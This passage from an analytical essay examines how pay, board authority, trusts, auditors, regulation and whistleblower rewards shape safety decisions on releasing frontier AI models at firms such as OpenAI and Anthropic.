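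Even a clear improvement would be hard to attribute to executive pay. In September 2024 Microsoft reported that it had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on the initiative, and it changed its rules for software development at the same time. The reform in Gujarat also combined several changes, but it had a comparison group that kept the old arrangements, which Microsoft lacks.

### Where incentives worked

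Pay made people more honest or more careful in Gujarat and in the Indian loan experiment. In both cases, someone with no stake in the answer could check the work. In Gujarat, engineers from colleges that did not compete for the same audits did the checking. In the loan experiment, the officers' work could be compared with repayment records they had never seen. At the American bank, the reviewers apparently missed what the officers had left out.

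Results also arrived often enough to distinguish good work from luck. Suppose an auditor falsifies 29% of readings, the rate under Gujarat's old system, and engineers recheck ten of the auditor's readings at random. They have about a 97% chance of catching at least one false reading. By contrast, the careless engineer in the earlier deferral example has only a 6% chance of an incident in three years.

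The people being paid also could not alter the result afterward. An Indian loan officer, for example, could not change whether a borrower had repaid. By contrast, the reported injury rate depends partly on the people whose bonus it determines, because a worker can decide not to report an injury and a manager can discourage the report.

Some safety work at an AI developer meets these conditions, and some does not:

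| Work | Can someone else recheck it? | How often do results arrive? | Can the staff alter the measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a successful attack by a model in a test | Yes, by repeating the attack | After each test | Hardly, if the system saves all records automatically |
| Blocking common kinds of misuse | Yes, with new attacks | Daily | Yes, if they classify the incidents |
| Reporting that a model has no dangerous skill | Only by repeating the search | Sometimes never | Yes, by searching less widely |
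| Preventing a rare catastrophe | Only in part | Perhaps never | Yes, by relying on milder measures |

The evidence supports modest bonuses for the work in the first two rows, provided that independent people confirm the attacks and classify the incidents. It gives little support for them in the last two rows, which include the judgments that matter most in a release decision. A large bonus for confirmed attacks could also draw evaluators away from their other work. Any such bonus should therefore go to a separate team of attackers, and the evaluators who make the final judgment should get a fixed salary.

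## What staff pay cannot change: authority, independence and legal duties

Even a well-designed bonus only improves the evidence that reaches the executives. In the earlier $100 billion example, a delay that cuts the risk of disaster by one percentage point is worth $100 million to a developer that bears a tenth of the harm, but costs it $200 million. The developer therefore releases the model even if the evaluators report honestly and the executives believe them.

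A stronger finding could change the decision. This developer waits if testing would cut the risk by more than two percentage points, while a developer that bore all the harm would wait for any cut above 0.2 points. If the cut is between 0.2 and two points, waiting is better for society, but reporting this honestly has no effect on the release. Above two points, honest reporting does stop the release, so paying for good evidence is still worthwhile.

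To change the release decision in the example, someone would have to make the executives bear more of the harm, give part of the decision to people with different stakes, or forbid the release by law.

### Formal and real authority

Giving other people a say helps only if they know enough to use it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a principal and an agent each try to find out which project is best. When only the agent succeeds, the principal usually accepts the agent's proposal, because choosing without that knowledge could be disastrous.

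Suppose a board learns enough to judge a release for itself 10% of the time, and the executives do so 90% of the time. The board then decides 10% of releases on its own judgment and follows the executives' judgment on 81% (90% of the remaining 90%), although it could legally overrule them every time. An evaluator who reports directly to the directors might increase the share of releases the board judges for itself more than any new legal power would.

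The right to decide also affects how hard people look for evidence. Suppose an evaluator values getting the course they think best at 1, and a search that succeeds with probability *e* costs them *e²/2* in effort. The executives find their own answer with probability *E*. If the executives have the final say, the evaluator's finding matters only when they have no answer, and the evaluator chooses:

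*e = 1 − E*

If the evaluator has the final say, the choice becomes:

*e = 1 − β · E*

*β* is how much the executives' preferred course is worth to the evaluator. With *E* at 0.5 and *β* at 0.4, the right to decide raises the evaluator's effort from 0.5 to 0.8, but the executives lose control of decisions on which the evaluator disagrees with them. Aghion and Tirole treat this as the basic trade-off in delegating authority.

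Staff with no formal authority can still influence executives who need their cooperation. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009), in *Optimal Dissent in Organizations*, model an organization in which a decision-maker picks a project and a subordinate carries it out. A subordinate who would have preferred another project works hard only if the evidence seems to support the choice, so the decision-maker has more reason to follow the evidence.

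For example, suppose a successful launch is worth $1 billion and a failed one is worth nothing. Launching now has an 80% chance of success if the engineers believe in it, but only 40% if they think it reckless. Launching later would be worth $600 million on average. If the engineers share the executives' enthusiasm, launching now is worth $800 million on average, so the executives go ahead. If the engineers object, it is worth $400 million, so the executives wait.

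The drawback is that dissenting engineers also work less hard when the executives are right. Landier and his co-authors find that dissent can be worth the lost effort when uncertainty is high and information is valuable, as is the case for many frontier releases. But engineers who own a lot of shares may want a quick launch as much as the executives do, and then the executives have less dissent to worry about.

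### How a veto can fail

A veto is the right to stop a release but not to order one. In the $100 billion example, a veto holder who counted all the harm would stop the release. But one who ignored the losses from delay would also stop a release when delay does society more harm than good.

A veto works only if its holder learns of the danger, is willing to act and can get others to follow the decision. If each of these happens 80% of the time when it is needed, the veto works about half the time.

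OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 but could not make the decision last. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman returned four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found a breakdown in trust, and OpenAI said that the directors had not acted over product safety or the pace of development, so the dismissal was not a safety veto.

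OpenAI's board had the formal authority to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many expected to sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Their pay cannot explain the whole revolt, since many staff admired Altman and thought the board had explained its decision badly. Still, even if the person who can veto a decision owns no shares, they may face opposition from hundreds of employees who do.

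Ben & Jerry's shows how a company can get around an independent board. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies agreed that an independent board would protect the brand's social mission while Unilever controlled finance and operations. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever sold the Israeli business the next year to a local company that would keep selling there. The board sued, but a judge refused to block the deal and the two sides later settled. A dispute over a safety veto could similarly depend on whether a release counts as a safety question or a commercial one.

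### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's framework gives the board's Safety and Security Committee more than an advisory role. The committee can review decisions and require reports from company leaders, and the board can reverse a decision, according to the framework text quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

The committee's position strengthened in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, agreed not to oppose the change if OpenAI accepted conditions. Under Delaware's terms, the committee belongs to the foundation and can order extra protections or halt a release, even one that would otherwise be allowed. Its chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's.

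The conditions also require the company's directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests on safety and security questions. The directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In the $100 billion example, directors who followed this rule would count all the harm and disregard the $200 million in lost profit, so they would wait.

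A director could still use the mission to argue for commercial aims, by claiming that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of a careless rival, and might sincerely believe it. An attorney general who suspected a breach would have to find out what the directors had actually considered, which the meeting minutes may not show.

The conditions may also change. One critic told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a good price, the company might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. Commercial pressure would then affect the rules themselves, much as it may have affected Anthropic's pledge to pause.

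### Anthropic's trust after the listing

Anthropic's directors have a looser duty, because they must balance shareholders' interests with those of the public. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the company warns investors it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission. The balancing duty therefore allows the directors to accept a costly delay, but does not specify when they must.

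The public cannot easily enforce this duty. Under Delaware law, only shareholders above a minimum size can sue over the balance the directors strike. At a listed company, the minimum is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price, the minimum was about 24,100 shares. Someone who is harmed by a release but owns no shares cannot sue on this ground, although other laws may help.

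Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to represent wider interests. Its five trustees choose new members in consultation with the company, so Anthropic has some influence over who oversees it. When the economist Ben Bernanke became a trustee, Anthropic described the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI.

The trust exercises this check mainly by choosing and removing directors. According to Kingston, a professor of business ethics, trust-appointed directors became a majority of the board in April 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan. The trust cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, and Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that it does not set strategy or direct daily work. To stop a release that the directors support, it would normally have to replace them, and the launch could happen first. It has a more direct say when a Risk Report relies partly on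 marginal risk, because it must then approve the report.

The directors the trust chooses can have their own financial stakes. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the members of the board's safety and risk committee are Narasimhan, who runs Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Financial Express lists a proposed $3 million share purchase by Liddell. If he bought those shares, a warning that cut their price by 10% would cost him $300,000, twice what the evaluator lost in the earlier example. Trustees who own no shares therefore oversee releases partly through directors who may own them.

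The founders separately hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. Libnanews reports that the seven founders decide by majority how to cast these votes, so Dario Amodei does not control the votes alone. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, the company takes back the special share after a further 450 days. The trust keeps its power to appoint some directors, and ordinary shareholders elect the rest.

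Fortune reported that, before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could end Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found voting thresholds for such changes in the company's charter, but the writer was still concerned after finding them. A commenter on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* cited OpenAI as a reason not to assume that formal power matches actual power. On thezvi's reading, founders and employees acting together can now overrule the trust, and he thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

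The table compares the two companies' arrangements.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The nonprofit foundation | The trust chooses a majority, and shareholders choose the rest |
| Who besides the executives can stop a release | The foundation's safety committee | The directors, and the trust when it must approve a Risk Report |
| What directors may weigh in a safety decision | The mission only | Shareholders' finances, people affected and the mission |
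| Who could weaken the arrangement | OpenAI, if the attorneys general agree | Founders and employees together, on thezvi's reading |

OpenAI has the stricter rule for safety decisions. Neither company's outside overseers can use their powers well without information from the company's own staff.

### Legal duties and written promises

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers staff incentives. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to promote a healthy risk culture. One example the Code gives of such a culture is that staff who assess or reduce severe risks have enough independence, and incentives that encourage unbiased assessment and discourage excessive risk-taking.

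The Code does not mention cash pay, shares or bonuses, so a developer could claim to meet this promise while paying its evaluators mostly in equity. A regulator would have to show that the incentives were bad enough to breach a broad promise. The EU's rule for bank control staff is more specific and forbids linking their pay to the performance of the business they check.

Legal penalties can also change what executives stand to lose. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a general-purpose AI developer's worldwide annual revenue. thezvi puts Anthropic's revenue for the year to September 2026 at $35 billion, and a company with that revenue could be fined up to $1.05 billion. If releasing the model in the $100 billion example carried a one-in-ten chance of that fine, waiting would be worth another $105 million to the developer, for a total of $205 million. That is just above the cost of delay,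 so the developer would wait.

California's SB 53 has a much weaker effect in this example. Stelling and colleagues note that it fines developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own safety frameworks, but that what counts as a violation is unclear. Even if a company were sure to be fined $1 million, the value of waiting would rise only from $100 million to $101 million. A careful company might still want to avoid the publicity of a fine.

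Under SB 53, what a developer can be fined for depends partly on its own promises, many of which are vague. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The table shows selected scores for independent checks.

| Company | Internal audit | Board risk committee | Staff or committee that can challenge management | Outside audit |
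|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% |
| Meta | 0% | 10% or less | 25% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% |
| G42 | 25% | 10% or less | 50% | 90% |

Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, which would check whether the safety process works and report to the board instead of the executives. OpenAI scored only 50% for challenging management because its leaders can make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic's outside reviews were to check whether it had followed its procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were safe.

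These scores measure written commitments, so a careful company with a short policy document would score badly. The assessors work at SaferAI, which promotes stronger risk management, and they acknowledge that scoring requires judgment. Anthropic has rewritten its policy since the version they scored. Even so, most of the missing checks already exist elsewhere. Banks and airlines have long used internal auditors and risk committees, and a company that adopted the best governance commitment of each of its peers would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%.

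### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Outside auditors usually want to keep the developer as a client, even though they get no bonus from a launch. Suppose an audit firm expects $5 million a year in profit from a developer for five years. A harsh report that raises the chance of losing the contract by 20 percentage points would cost the firm $5 million in expected profit. Auditors' concern for their reputations does not always outweigh this incentive. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that proved badly misleading.

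*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that a developer could not shop for a lenient firm. People moving between developers and auditors would first have to wait out a cooling-off period. A separate body would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

Another proposal from 2026 would bar lead auditors from owning equity in the company they audit, as American rules already do for financial auditors. This would remove the conflict of interest that shares create, but the audit firm would still depend on the fee the company pays it. Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. One model is the Gujarat trial, in which a central fund paid the auditors and the factories did not choose them.

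Embedded evaluators would work inside a developer while answering to another organization. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them in September 2026, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to thezvi, Anthropic is willing to accept the evaluators even if other developers don't, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. The evaluators may therefore learn a great deal about a dangerous model without the power to stop it.

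It is unclear who will pay the evaluators. If the developer does, they will have much the same conflict of interest as an ordinary audit firm. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to their models. A shared fund could pay more evaluators without letting each developer choose its own, but developers that jointly controlled the fund could still underfund it.

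Embedded evaluators also need the right to publish. All 12 frameworks scored zero on whether they promise to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference or suppression. If evaluators can report a danger only to executives, the decision stays with people who may already know about it. A right to tell the board or a regulator would give evaluators more influence, though not a veto.

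Six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, which could increase demand for auditors. The Associated Press reported that the Accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These measures could fill gaps in the developers' frameworks, but the Accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company that breaks it risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, and the consequences of either are hard to predict.

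### Whistleblower protection and rewards

If executives overrule an evaluator, the evaluator can still warn an outside authority. SB 53 bans retaliation against staff who assess or manage the most serious risks when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It also requires large developers to set up an internal channel for anonymous reports. These protections cover much of what a risk evaluator would need to report, but employers may still retaliate despite the ban.

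*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Employers or others retaliated in 57–67% of the cases, and 43–57% of the whistleblowers suffered career damage. Half first reported the problem inside their organization, but more than 80% eventually went outside it.

At least 87% of the whistleblowers studied seemed to have moral motives, while money played a part in 27% of cases. Beri and Baker still recommend rewards, because few of these whistleblowers had been offered one. They suggest 10–30% of the resulting fine, the range that American financial regulators pay.

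A percentage of a small fine may not be worth much to a highly paid evaluator. The evaluator in the earlier example earns $2 million a year and would lose $150,000 on shares. If reporting to a regulator also brings a 50% chance of dismissal and the loss of a year's pay, the expected loss is $1.15 million. If one report in ten leads to a fine, the reward has to exceed $11.5 million to cover that loss. If the reward is 30% of the fine, the fine would have to be about $38 million, far above SB 53's maximum for one violation. An evaluator with strong moral reasons to report would need a smaller reward.

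The 30 cases came from lists of well-known whistleblowers, so they leave out people who stayed silent and nearly everyone whose warnings were ignored. The cases therefore cannot show that a reward or a legal protection would produce more warnings. Beri and Baker also recommend having enough staff to process the reports, because large rewards may attract weak claims as well as good ones.

Rewards have a more basic limit, because a regulator can pay a share of a fine only if someone has broken a rule. In the $100 billion example, the developer might test the model properly, publish an honest report and release the model despite a 2% chance of disaster. Unless a law forbids that level of risk, an evaluator can warn the public but has no violation to report.

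### What outside control costs

Independent auditors often have less access to information than staff do. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to model internals, governance records and staff interviews, and they define four levels of assurance based on how much an auditor must take on trust. The best current practice reaches only the first level. The two highest are not yet feasible, so today's auditors cannot rule out serious deception by the developer.

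Giving auditors more access also creates risks. If an auditor can copy a model's weights, a thief has another possible way to steal them, and a developer may share less if it fears that its secrets will reach a rival. Embedded evaluators can avoid some of these risks by working on the company's premises. But they may become friends with the people whose work they check, and a developer that dislikes their report could make the next one harder to write by answering questions slowly.

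Strict independence rules also reduce the number of people who can test models. Suppose 100 people are skilled enough to test a frontier model and 60 of them have worked for a developer in the past two years. A two-year cooling-off period would leave 40. Those testers would have fewer conflicts of interest but might miss dangers that a former insider would recognize. A shorter period for people who have sold their shares could be a reasonable compromise.

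Outside review also slows releases. If each day of delay costs $5 million, a two-week review costs $70 million. That is worthwhile for society if the review cuts the chance of a $100 billion harm by more than 0.07 percentage points. Reviewing a minor update might not reduce the risk that much, so a developer and its auditors need rules about which changes require a full review.

Delaying a release can increase the danger when the new version fixes a weakness that attackers are already using. A company should be able to release an urgent fix first and review it afterward. Someone other than the product team should decide what counts as urgent, because a team that is late for a launch could describe almost any new model as a security improvement.
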